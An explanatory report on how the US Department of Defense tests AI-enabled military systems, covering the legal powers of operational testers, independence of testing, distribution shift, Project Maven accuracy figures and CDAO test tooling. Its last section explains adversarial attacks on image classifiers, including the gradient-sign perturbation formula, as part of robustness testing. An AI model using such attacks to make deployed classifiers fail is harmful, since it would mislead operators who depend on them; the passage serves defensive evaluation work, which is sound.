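# How the US Department of Defense Tests AI-Enabled Systems

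## Who tests US military systems, and how independent are they?

The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, buys most of its weapons from private contractors through programme offices in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Federal law generally bars a major weapon from full-rate production until troops have tested it in realistic combat conditions and an official outside the programme has reported on the results. Congress created these requirements in the 1980s with tanks, aircraft and missiles in mind.

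Many military systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, such as the software that picks out vehicles in a drone's video feed. An AI-enabled system is the whole military system around one or more of these components, including its sensors, other software and human operators. The Pentagon has been rewriting its test guidance for these systems since about 2019. Much of that work is an attempt to extend the existing test arrangement to learned components, so this section describes the existing arrangement first.

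### Developmental, operational and live fire testing

Developmental testing happens while engineers are still working on the design. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says its aim is to ensure that a system can meet its design requirements. Contractors do part of the testing and government engineers do the rest. If a specification calls for a radar to detect a fighter at a given distance, the testers fly a fighter at that distance and check whether the radar detects it. A failure at this stage is useful because engineers can still change the design.

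Operational testing assesses whether ordinary troops can do their job with the finished system. Section 139 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the body of federal law on the armed forces, defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine a weapon's effectiveness and suitability for "typical military users". Effectiveness is roughly whether a unit with the system can accomplish its mission. Suitability covers reliability, maintenance, training, safety and the operator's workload. A radar that meets its full specification can still fail operational testing if the crew cannot read the display under fire or the generator breaks down every second day.

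Section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires live fire testing, in which testers attack a vehicle or aircraft with real munitions that an enemy would be likely to use. The vehicle or aircraft carries its normal load of fuel and explosives, and the tests focus mainly on what would happen to the people inside. Testers test a new missile by firing it at realistic targets. Testing must start early enough for engineers to fix the problems it reveals. The Secretary of Defense can waive the tests if they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must certify this to Congress and explain how else the department will evaluate the system. The department's current policy, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), goes further than the statute by extending live fire testing to cyberattack, jamming and other threats that involve no explosion.

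### Why Congress created an operational test director

By the early 1980s, each military service had a test agency separate from the commands that developed and used its equipment, according to the Department of Defense's report on testing in fiscal 1983. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified in June 1983 that test quality had improved since the early 1970s, but it also pointed to its many reports of tests that were not comprehensive, realistic or rigorous.

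Part of the problem was above the service agencies, where a single Pentagon official was then the focal point for both developmental and operational testing. GAO later reported that the new office was created because acquisition officials had conflicts of interest in overseeing operational tests, which had led to inadequate testing and to weapons that performed poorly in the field.

Senator William Roth described the incentives at a hearing on 23 June 1983, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019). Roth said that the contractor wants to reach production as fast as possible, and so do the officers and civilians in the Pentagon, "because their names, their reputations are at stake". He saw benefits in that haste, provided that someone independent checked what the weapon could do. His argument holds even if everyone acts in good faith, and it applies equally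 to a programme office that has promised its superiors a working AI model.

The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office. According to a letter from lawmakers (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), the scandals behind the vote included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The law passed in September 1983 and the office opened that November. Its position has never been entirely secure. In December 1995, a conference committee was considering whether to abolish it, and a senator who had helped write the 1983 law defended it on the Senate floor (Congressional Record, 1995).

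### The offices and their legal powers

The President appoints the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from civilian life, with the Senate's consent. The President can also dismiss the director, but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. Section 139 makes the director and staff independent of every official responsible for acquisition, and allows the director to go to the Secretary without anyone's approval. Under an older version, the director reported to the Secretary personally, with no review in between. Congress removed that sentence in 1993 and added the present, softer wording a year later.

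The same section gives the director access to any department records and data the job requires, and the right to place observers at any operational test. The director sends Congress an annual report by 31 January, with an unclassified version if the main one is classified. The statute does not mention publication. In August 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the public versions had ended.

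The director's stronger powers come from Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Operational testing of a major programme cannot begin until the director has approved the test plan and its funding in writing. The director also decides how many copies of the weapon the programme must buy for the test. Afterwards, the director reports on whether the test was adequate and whether it confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive the report exactly as the Secretary received it, so nobody can soften it on the way. The final decision to go beyond low-rate production must wait until the report arrives.

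The department does not have to follow the report's advice. Section 4171 does not require a favourable verdict, and the Secretary can buy a weapon that the director has called ineffective. The director's influence comes from the ability to delay a test and to embarrass the people running a programme in front of the committees that fund it.

These powers apply to major programmes and to others the director selects, for example because Congress takes a close interest or the system provides a critical capability. Together, these programmes make up the oversight list. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, the year of deep staff cuts at the office.

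Congress amended section 139 in December 2025. The new text, which appears in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. It also gives the director a new first duty, which is to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the defense acquisition system. This duty is in tension with the older clause that makes the director independent of the people who run that system.

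Developmental testing belongs to a separate Pentagon office, which reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Section 139 allows the operational test director to advise on developmental testing but not to be given responsibility for it. For the largest class of programmes, where the Pentagon rather than a service normally makes the main decisions, the Under Secretary approves the developmental part of the test strategy. For other programmes under developmental oversight, the Under Secretary can only analyse the data and advise the decision-maker.

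Neither office runs many tests itself. The services' operational test agencies plan and run the operational tests and write their own evaluations. These agencies include the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. For programmes too small to count as major, the agencies also decide how many test articles to buy.

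The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the newest of these bodies, leads the adoption of AI across the department and succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) tasks it with issuing guidance, methods and best practices for testing AI, and policy on writing testable requirements for AI-enabled systems. It also works with the two test offices on common tools. Its listed duties do not include approving test plans, so it has little power of its own over a programme manager who ignores its advice.

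### One drone, from test strategy to fielding

Suppose the Army sets out to buy an armed drone. An onboard model trained on aerial photographs marks possible enemy vehicles in the video, and a soldier on the ground decides whether to launch a small missile. The programme is expensive enough to count as major, so it goes on the oversight list.

Before testing starts, the programme manager forms a test team that includes the developmental testers, the Army's operational test agency, future users, intelligence staff and someone from the operational test director's office. While others are still drafting the requirements and the contract, this team writes the test strategy, which sets out what the programme will test, how, and which decisions the results will inform. The strategy centres on a chart that pairs each coming decision with the measurements needed to make it. If the Army must decide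 in year three whether to build prototypes, the chart shows what the Army should know about the drone by then. The team revises the strategy at each major decision, and the operational test director has to approve it.

The contractor then builds early versions and tests them, and government developmental testers check them against the specification, such as whether the drone can stay up for six hours and whether the model finds a truck at three kilometres. Operational testers may already be present at this stage. In an early operational assessment, they look for problems in design documents and early data, and in a later operational assessment, they have a trained unit use pre-production drones. The Department of Defense instruction encourages operational testers to reuse developmental data where it is good enough, under a formal scoring process that also checks whether later hardware or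 software changes have made the older results invalid.

Live fire testers shoot the missile at vehicles configured for combat. The survivability requirement in section 4172 covers systems with features that protect their users, so it less obviously applies to the drone, which carries no one. The Secretary can still designate the drone as a covered system. Even without that designation, testers would examine how jamming or a cyberattack affects it under the broader department policy.

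Before initial operational testing, a readiness review covers the earlier results and any remaining risks. In the test, soldiers with normal training face a mock enemy that hides, jams and attacks the network. They fly drones that match the production model. The test team cannot drop a trial or otherwise change the approved plan without the director's agreement, and if data are missing, the test remains incomplete unless the director waives the requirement.

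Section 4171 bars the contractor's employees from involvement in conducting the test, except for people who would operate, maintain or support the drone in combat. A company technician who will repair drones at the front may therefore repair them at the test range, but a company data scientist may not step in to help, even if they know why the model misreads wet roads. Contractors who took part in development also may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. The director may not hire them as advisers on the same system without finding in writing that there are sufficient safeguards to ensure impartiality. The department's Inspector General reviews that finding.

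The Army's test agency and the director's staff each analyse the results separately. The director's report goes to the Secretary, two under secretaries and Congress, and the decision on full-rate production can follow. If the Army has been sending drones to units in the meantime, the director must report as soon as practicable after that earlier decision. Testing continues after fielding whenever the drone, its mission or the enemy changes, and the department expects this follow-on testing to be more frequent for AI-enabled systems. A manual of December 2024 deals with such systems in detail. (The instruction refers to it as 5000.97, but the right number is 5000.101.)

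A drone on a faster acquisition route would go through fewer checks. In the "middle tier" of acquisition, which exists for rapid prototyping and fielding, an operational demonstration replaces the initial operational test, though the department's rules treat the demonstration as a full test if the system is going straight into service. The biggest exception comes from a December 2025 law, whose text appears in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*. The law created an alternative pathway for software programmes begun after that date and for any others that the Secretary designates. These programmes need no initial operational test under section 4171. The director may not require advance approval of their plans, but instead gets unrestricted access to the raw test data.

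### Independent verification and validation

Software engineers have their own form of outside checking, called independent verification and validation (IV&V). A body separate from the developer checks whether a system meets its specification (verification) and whether it serves its purpose (validation). In Pentagon test documents, "verification and validation" often refers more narrowly to checking computer simulations before testers rely on their output.

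IEEE 1012, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for verification and validation, divides independence into three kinds. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in building the system, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools where possible. Managerial independence means a separate organisation chooses what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developer's permission. Financial independence means the developer does not control the checkers' budget.

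By that standard, operational testing does well on technical independence because it excludes contractor staff and includes two separate analyses. The director's office also rates highly on managerial independence. The service test agencies' managerial independence is less clear. They are outside the programme office but belong to the same service that wants the weapon, which is a large part of why Congress put a director above them.

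The testers' independence is weakest in funding. Under section 4171, the money for the required operational tests comes from the funds for the system being tested, so a programme manager who has overspent on development has a direct interest in a smaller test. The law offers some protection. The director approves the test plan and its projected funding and sets the number of test articles, and the director's office has its own line in the President's budget. Still, this arrangement does not meet the IEEE 1012 definition of financial independence.

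The larger difference is in when the checkers work and what they examine. IV and V analysts work alongside a project from start to finish, checking the requirements for gaps, the design for mistakes and the code for faults, often long before there is anything to run. Operational testers deliver their main judgement near the end, on whether a unit could carry out its mission, such as finding and hitting enemy vehicles. Under Section 4171, an assessment based only on simulation, or only on requirements, design specifications and other programme documents, does not count as operational testing. Congress had good reason for the rule, because it had learned to distrust weapons that had been shown to work only on paper. But the rule leaves the work closest to IV and V to developmental testers, who are less independent than operational testers.

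Early operational assessments and shared test data are supposed to narrow the gap but have not narrowed it much. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the department's test policies with the practices of leading companies, such as involving testers early. Those practices were largely missing from the policies for the major capability and middle tier routes, which account for most weapons spending.

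### Training data, test data and scores

Some of the most important decisions about a learned component come very early, in the choice of data. To make the drone's vehicle detector, a developer collects training data, which are aerial photographs in which people have marked the vehicles. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its output matches the marks. The developer uses a second set of photographs, the validation data, to compare versions of the model and choose between them. A third set, the test data, should play no part in either step, so that the developer can fairly estimate how the model will do on new photographs and does not mistake memorisation for an ability to detect vehicles.

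"Validation" in this sense is an ordinary step in building a model and has little to do with the validation in IV and V. The developer normally picks all three sets, so a good score on the test data is still the developer's own assessment.

The scores need some care too. Suppose the test data consist of 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show a vehicle, and the detector produces these results:

| | Vehicle present | No vehicle |
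|---|---|---|
| Model flags a vehicle | 80 | 40 |
| Model flags nothing | 20 | 860 |

Accuracy is the share of all photographs that the model gets right, here 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never flagged anything would score 90% on the same mostly empty photographs. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the model finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80%.

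Most detectors give each possible vehicle a confidence score, and developers can usually choose how high the score must be to raise a flag. A lower threshold catches more real vehicles but causes more false alarms. A developmental tester can check whether 80% recall meets the specification, but an operational tester also has to find out how a tired soldier responds after dozens of false alarms.

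## Why did established test practice not fit machine learning?

A test covers only a small sample of the situations a weapon will face. To judge the weapon from that sample, testers of conventional systems rely on four assumptions. The first is that engineers can trace each requirement to a part of the design they can inspect. The second is that troops receive the same version the testers tried. The third is that performance between two tested conditions falls between the two results. The fourth is that a weapon that passed last year would pass again this year.

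Machine learning, the process that produces learned components, weakens all four. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), from the Department of Defense's developmental test office, concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It gives five reasons: unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, complex and opaque models, very large numbers of parameters, and a complicated dependence on the training data.

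The guidebook exempts AI that consists of hand-written rules, such as older expert systems and grammar checkers. For a tester, these are "just software", so the standard methods apply.

### Requirements without readable logic

Suppose a missile must not arm until it is 200 metres from its launcher. An engineer can find the lines of code that compare the distance with 200, check them, and look for any way the program could skip them. Much of independent verification and validation (IV&V) consists of this kind of tracing.

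No line of code in the drone's vehicle detector defines a truck. Programmers wrote the software that trains and runs the model, and analysts can check that software in the usual way. But the model's ability to pick out a truck depends on its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusted. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a single one generally has no straightforward meaning, so even an analyst with full access to the model could not point to the part that meets the requirement. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) distinguishes AI-enabled systems from conventional ones by this lack of hand-written decision logic.

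Some of the requirement ends up in the objective function, the formula that scores a model during training. In the guidebook's hypothetical example, a contract for a chemical weapons detector rewards a high detection rate, so the developer trains the model with a heavy penalty for missed attacks. False alarms will then tend to rise, possibly until the detector is useless on a real mission, even though it meets the specification. An independent analyst could catch this mistake by reading the objective function and examining the data. Some tracing is therefore still possible, but it can only show what the developer trained the model to do, and the trained model may do something else.

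Requirements are also harder to write for AI. A tester given the requirement "detects targets as well as humans" has to decide whether it means the best human or the average one, and whether typical performance matters more than the worst mistakes. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, such comparisons are a problem for any system but a worse one for AI, because human performance varies especially widely on the tasks that AI is likely to take over.

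### A configuration that keeps changing

In the operational test of the Army drone, soldiers flew drones that matched the production model. Requiring this match is less useful if the production model changes every month. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023), a presentation from the operational test director's office, described weapon systems "built to change over time", potentially in real time. The office had yet to define adequate testing for such systems, and Alexander warned that the services might field them before it did.

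An ordinary software patch usually leaves the rest of the program alone, but retraining a detector to recognise trucks in snow may alter parameters throughout the model and can make it worse at something it used to do well. Training also involves chance, and the Department of Defense manual tells testers to allow for the possibility that several training runs on the same data will produce different models. A developer who repeats the training may therefore not get the model that passed testing.

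A model can change even without retraining. Developers often compress a model or convert it to another format so it can run on a small computer aboard a drone. The manual requires testers to consider the effects of these changes, since a score from the laboratory version may not hold for the version on the drone.

The developmental test office's guidebook calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past" because the military plans to keep retraining AI-enabled systems in use. The technology itself does not rule out a fixed configuration, since a developer can freeze a model after training, which makes it as fixed as any other software. A programme could release one new version a year and test each one, although it would then use an outdated model for longer. Under either approach, testers must also decide how much testing to repeat after each update.

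### Gaps between the test points

A radar test that varies six conditions, such as range, altitude and rain, with five settings for each, has 15,625 possible combinations. Testers may have time for a few dozen. They choose these with a statistical method called design of experiments, then fit a smooth curve or surface to the results to estimate how the radar would perform in the rest.

This works because physical systems mostly behave smoothly and engineers tend to know where they do not. For example, an aircraft's behaviour can change abruptly near the speed of sound, and two-way voice communication gets much worse as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Testers can add test points around both thresholds.

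For most uses of machine learning, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, no theory predicts where performance will change abruptly, as an aircraft's does near the sound barrier. Poor performance may occur in scattered pockets throughout the operating range rather than at its edges. A tiny change in an image can sharply change the output. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a Department of Defense web page, describes "chaotic changes in response to small input variations". Because nobody can recreate an outdoor scene exactly, a tester who sees a failure may be unable to reproduce it.

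Average performance is easier to estimate. If the drone finds 90% of trucks at one kilometre and 70% at three, a sensible guess for two kilometres is about 80%. According to the guidebook, conventional experiment design may still work for estimating averages. It works badly for the worst cases. Many standard statistical methods assume that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with very large errors extremely rare. The errors of learned models often include extreme outliers, so a low average error is weak evidence that the model will never label an ambulance as a tank. Testers have to search for such errors deliberately, using the result of each trial to choose the next.

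### Distribution shift, with numbers

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It can make a sound test result misleading even if the model hasn't changed.

Take a detector that finds 95% of targets in clear weather and 40% in snow. Its overall recall is an average of these two figures, weighted by the share of targets in each kind of weather. Here are the results for 1,000 targets in a test that was mostly in clear weather, and for 1,000 targets in a winter deployment:

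| | Test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Targets in clear weather | 900 | 300 |
| Found in clear weather | 855 | 285 |
| Targets in snow | 100 | 700 |
| Found in snow | 40 | 280 |
| Overall recall | 89.5% | 56.5% |

The detector missed 105 targets in the test and 435 in the deployment, although it performed as well in each kind of weather as it had in the test.

If *s* is the share of targets in snow, overall recall is 0.95 − 0.55*s*. The detector therefore meets a specification of 80% recall only if at most 27% of targets are in snow. A programme office could make the same detector pass or fail by choosing when to run the test, which is one reason to have someone outside the office choose the timing.

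Testers can easily fix this version of the problem by reporting recall separately for clear weather and snow, so that a commander can calculate the expected recall for any mix of the two. This doesn't work for conditions the test left out. If no vehicle in the test was under a camouflage net, the commander has no recall figure for that condition to include in the average. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), deployed models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data.

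A shift can also sharply reduce precision while recall stays the same. The vehicle detector in the earlier table found 80 of 100 vehicles and raised 40 false alarms on 900 empty photographs, for a precision of 67%. If the drone moved to a quieter area, where only 10 photographs in 1,000 show a vehicle, the detector would find 8 vehicles and raise 44 false alarms at the same recall and false alarm rate. Precision would fall to 15%, and the soldier watching the screen would see more than five false alarms for every vehicle correctly detected.

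Engineers use the word "drift" for the loss of performance that follows such changes over time. The causes include new missions, general changes in the world and the enemy's response, which matters more in war than in most commercial uses of AI. An enemy who learns that the detector is poor in snow will try to move in snow, so the detector will face snow more often than the weather records suggest. *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, a CDAO presentation (Elliott, 2022), gives both data drift and adaptation by adversaries as reasons to continue testing after deployment. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends comparing recent inputs with the original data, but recording those inputs may take extra instruments that no single mission would require.

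### The Air Force's target-recognition algorithm

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program, Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well when it searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. When the Air Force had it search for several missiles in data from another sensor, almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

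The 90% was the algorithm's own estimate of how often it was right on the new data, though people sometimes retell the story as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. The article gives no measured accuracy for the original conditions, so the size of the fall is unknown. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. The 25% is a general's rough recollection in a talk, without a number of trials or a definition of accuracy.

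The gap between 25% and 90% is still informative, because detections scored at 90% should be right about nine times in ten if a model's confidence scores are reliable. Here the scores stayed high on the data where the algorithm was least reliable, so a confidence threshold would probably have removed few of the errors.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The obvious fix is more varied data, but militaries have trouble getting it, according to the article. A car company can photograph pedestrians from every angle, but the Air Force can't photograph Chinese or Russian missiles that way.

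### Project Maven's published figures

Project Maven began in 2017 as the Pentagon's flagship effort to bring AI into military work, starting with detecting objects in drone video. A week after combat trials began, its algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cited Defense One.

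The best-known later figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. As Kyiv Independent summarised them, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. Air Force Times repeated the figures in 2026 as accuracy for "objects" in general, with Maven below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It is unclear from either version whether the figures measure recall, precision or something else. Neither version includes the soldiers' score in snow, so it is also unclear whether snow hurts the model more than it hurts people.

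The early 80% and the later 60% should not be read as a decline, because they may reflect different sensors, places and targets. Changes in scenery alone seem to have a large effect. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also had trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

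These numbers are old and are a poor guide to what the current models can do. More recent public information is mostly about speed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023, describes its computer vision as having "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The agency said in The Cipher Brief that latency, the delay before a model delivers its detections, had improved by 80% in a year. NGA's director said in a 2025 conference speech, reported by Breaking Defense (2025), that one unit's targeting cell had gone from hours to minutes in an exercise. None of this shows how often the detections are right.

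In August 2024 the agency started a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). MeriTalk later reported that the agency had accredited two models, one of them Maven's, using formal criteria and a standard summary of each model's properties. Accreditation may well involve good accuracy data, but an outsider cannot tell from accreditation alone how a model performs in snow. Journalists were still quoting the 2024 figures two years later, which suggests that the Pentagon had published nothing newer.

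### How much of the problem is old?

Nobody could test complex software exhaustively before machine learning either. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years.

Human operators are even harder to test. They vary from person to person and from day to day, and no analyst can inspect their reasoning. The military has always sent them to war after testing them on a tiny fraction of what they might face. Distribution shift is also familiar. A conventional infrared sensor can perform worse in snow too, and the weighted average in the table would apply to it unchanged. On this view, the Pentagon has given new names to problems that competent operational testers already knew how to handle.

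Much of established test practice still makes sense for learned components, including realistic conditions, ordinary users, a mock enemy and a tester who does not work for the programme. The model is also not to blame for every failure of the system around it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had been involved in choosing the target. Air Force Times reported that former military officials blamed people instead, because humans had curated the outdated data that Maven received. The Pentagon had not yet given an official explanation. If the former officials are right, the cause was an out-of-date target file, which no test of an image detector would have found.

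But the reply works much better for some of the four assumptions than for others. It is convincing on whether a passed test stays valid, because new enemies and climates have always made old results unreliable. It is fairly convincing on changing configurations, since ordinary software also gets frequent updates, although those are easier to confine to one part of the program.

Engineers based their trust in conventional software on reading its code as well as testing it. If the code treats every altitude above 3,000 metres in the same way, a few tests above that height can justify confidence about the rest. A learned component has little readable logic, so a tester has the results at the tested points and little reason, beyond the statistics, to expect the same in between.

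The comparison with people has limits as well. Commanders cannot inspect a soldier's reasoning, but they know from long experience how soldiers fail, for example when tired, frightened or badly trained. A soldier who has learned to recognise a tank in summer will usually recognise one in winter, or at least hesitate. Soldiers also make different mistakes from one another, but if the Army copies one detector to a thousand drones, they all have the same blind spots, and an enemy who finds one can use it against every drone.

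A human check on the output does not fully solve the problem either. A September report by Breaking Defense (2025) described AI-generated battle plans with subtle errors, such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. Noticing such a mistake requires expertise and more time than a glance at the screen.

Mathematical proof might eventually help justify some conclusions about inputs that nobody has tested. Analysts can sometimes use formal methods to calculate a limit on how wrong a trained model can be over a whole range of inputs. The Department of Defense guidebook encourages testers to use these methods, but describes their application to machine learning as still largely research.

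## How are AI models tested before operational testing begins?

Much of the testing of learned components happens before operational testing, often on a computer with stored images. Operational tests are expensive, and failures in them can be hard to diagnose. If soldiers using a vehicle detector miss a truck in haze, the cause could be the model, the camera, the radio link or the person watching the screen, and the test team may have no flights left to find out which. The CDAO and the developmental test office have each published advice on how to do this early testing, and the CDAO also pays for software that does some of it.

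### The CDAO's frameworks

The CDAO (2024) announced its four test and evaluation strategy frameworks on 20 May 2024. They cover the model on its own, the model's integration into a system, its use by people, and operational performance. The plans that Elliott presented in 2022 also included a framework for responsible AI and one for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is fit for a stated use.

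The frameworks are for working-level testers who know little about AI. The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a slide presentation from February 2024, says the aim is to get them to "an ~80-90% solution". The office planned to add technical explanations of particular methods and guidebooks with sample code for particular uses.

Model testing covers the trained model and its data. For the Army drone, testers would measure the detector's precision and recall at different distances and in different weather, its speed on the drone's small computer, and the reliability of its confidence scores. Besides an overall score, the integration testers need to know exactly which version of the model was tested and in which conditions it performed poorly, so that they can repeat those conditions with the real camera.

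Integration testing examines a model's reliability, functionality, interoperability, compatibility and security once it is part of a system. A detector trained on sharp colour photographs may then receive compressed grey video. If a truck is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour and the box marking it takes two seconds to reach the soldier's screen, the truck will have moved about 33 metres and the box may surround empty road. The people who plan the tests with soldiers can use these results to reproduce the delays and dropped frames that soldiers will experience.

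The third framework covers human systems integration, or how well the system and its users work together. According to the CDAO presentation, this testing checks whether the system helps people observe and orient themselves, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. Testers could count how many of the detector's mistakes soldiers catch and how many correct detections they reject, and time each decision. Operational testers can then concentrate on the weaknesses found, for example by having the mock enemy provoke the kind of false alarm that soldiers tend to believe.

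A unit may correctly identify fewer trucks than the model's score suggests. As a rough example, suppose the detector finds 80% of trucks, the system displays 95% of those detections in time, and soldiers accept 90% of the ones they see. The unit then correctly identifies 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 68%, of the trucks. This estimate assumes that each group of testers worked with the same mix of conditions. If the soldiers in the human trial saw mostly clear images, their acceptance rate in haze is probably lower than 90%.

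Teams also have to return to earlier steps. CDAO staff who had supported several programmes warned that a team's first metrics will be wrong and that its first split between training and test data will almost certainly need changing. They advised teams to save some data for later and to use test results to decide what data developers should collect and label next. This makes testing more useful to developers, but images used to guide changes to the model no longer count as test data.

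### A shared toolbox for testing models

A CDAO survey of demand for test infrastructure found that programmes were paying for their own AI test resources but still wanted support from the department. *CDAO JATIC*, a page by Kitware, one of the JATIC software's developers, describes the resulting tools as fragmented, with few guarantees that one programme's tools would work with another's.

The CDAO provides the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of software libraries from several companies and MIT. JATIC covers only the first framework, model testing, and began with image classification and object detection. The CDAO said it set this limit because tools for testing models are useful across many missions, while the later stages require knowledge of the particular system. This is a sensible place to start, but it leaves each programme to handle the harder stages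 itself.

The libraries need a common format to work together. MAITE, one of the JATIC libraries, supplies standard interfaces so that a tester can combine one organisation's model with another's images and a third's metric without writing new connecting code each time. Checkmaite provides a graphical interface to the tools for testers who would rather not write code. The CDAO presentation also describes RAVEN, a platform for organisations that lack the computing set-up to run the tools.

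Suppose a contractor has built an image classifier for the drone. The classifier labels each small picture cut from the video "tank", "truck", "car" or "no vehicle". The contractor reports 94% accuracy, and a government tester has the model, the images and the JATIC tools.

### The images come first

The tester can start by checking the data, before running the model. DataEval, the main JATIC library for analysing datasets, has tools that find duplicates, statistical outliers and poor-quality images, according to the Checkmaite documentation. Duplicates matter because successive frames of a video are nearly identical. If one frame is in the training data and the next is in the test data, the classifier can classify the second correctly because it has memorised the first, and the 94% then overstates how well it handles new images.

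Other checks look for bias and gaps. If nearly every tank in the collection stands on sand and nearly every truck stands on tarmac, the classifier may learn to tell sand from tarmac instead of tanks from trucks. A tool can detect this by measuring how strongly the vehicle labels correlate with other facts about the pictures, such as terrain or time of day, if someone recorded them. To find gaps, software typically converts each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures have similar lists, and then identifies pictures with few close neighbours. A lone photograph of a truck under trees suggests that the collection needs more like it.

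DataEval also offers ways to estimate whether a dataset is large enough and the best performance any model could achieve on it. The usual way to judge size is to train the model on increasingly large portions of the data and track the error rate. If the error is 20% with 1,000 images and 10% with 4,000, it halved when the data quadrupled. If that trend continues, the contractor would need about 16,000 images to reach 5%. The performance limit depends on what the images show. Suppose that in a tenth of them the vehicle is so small that a tank and a truck look the same and are equally likely. Any classifier will get half of those wrong, so more training can't raise its accuracy above 95%. Meeting a 98% requirement would take a better camera or a lower flight path.

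RealLabel and Terminus are two smaller tools. RealLabel uses a model's outputs to find pictures that people may have labelled wrongly. Terminus divides a dataset into training, validation and test sets while keeping the proportions of its subgroups similar in each.

Checking the image dataset resembles traditional independent verification and validation (IV&V), because an outside analyst can look for faults before the model runs. However, the tools mostly compare the images with one another. If the dataset has no images of vehicles under camouflage nets, the tools have no outlier to flag, and only someone who knows how the enemy hides its vehicles would notice the gap.

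### Worse pictures and hostile ones

The test images may be cleaner than those the drone will send back, so the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) alters them to imitate worse conditions. According to the CDAO table of tools, it does this using models of the sensor. These calculate how a particular lens, detector and altitude would affect the picture, so the tester can simulate a view from 3,000 metres rather than just add blur. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* explains how the altered images pass through MAITE's standard interface, which lets the tester score an AI model under different conditions.

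The results can change which model a programme chooses. Suppose the contractor's classifier is 94% accurate on the original images and a rival classifier is 91% accurate, but in simulated heavy blur their accuracy falls to 60% and 82% respectively. The rival is probably the better choice for a drone that flies high.

However, the toolkit starts from existing photographs. Blurring a summer picture of a truck doesn't put snow on its roof or tracks in the snow behind it. A score on altered images also depends on how closely the sensor model matches the real sensor, which the tester has to check with some real flights. I would treat a bad result as a reliable warning but a good one as provisional.

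An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input that makes the model fail. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox generates such attacks. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a web page for a DATAWorks conference talk, describes HEART, an extension of the toolbox that IBM made with JATIC for military uses such as drones and surveillance.

The simplest attacks work by adding up tiny changes to a picture's many pixels. A classifier might multiply each of 10,000 pixel brightnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, add up the results and answer "tank" if the total is above zero. An attacker could darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brighten the rest by the same amount. Nobody would notice, but the total would fall by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which may be enough to change the classifier's answer. Real classifiers are more complicated,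 but an attacker who has the model can calculate how its error changes with each pixel and do much the same thing. In symbols, the attacked picture is *x* + ε·sign(∇*L*), where *x* is the original picture, ε is the size of the change to each pixel, and ∇*L* lists how fast the model's error *L* rises as each pixel gets brighter.

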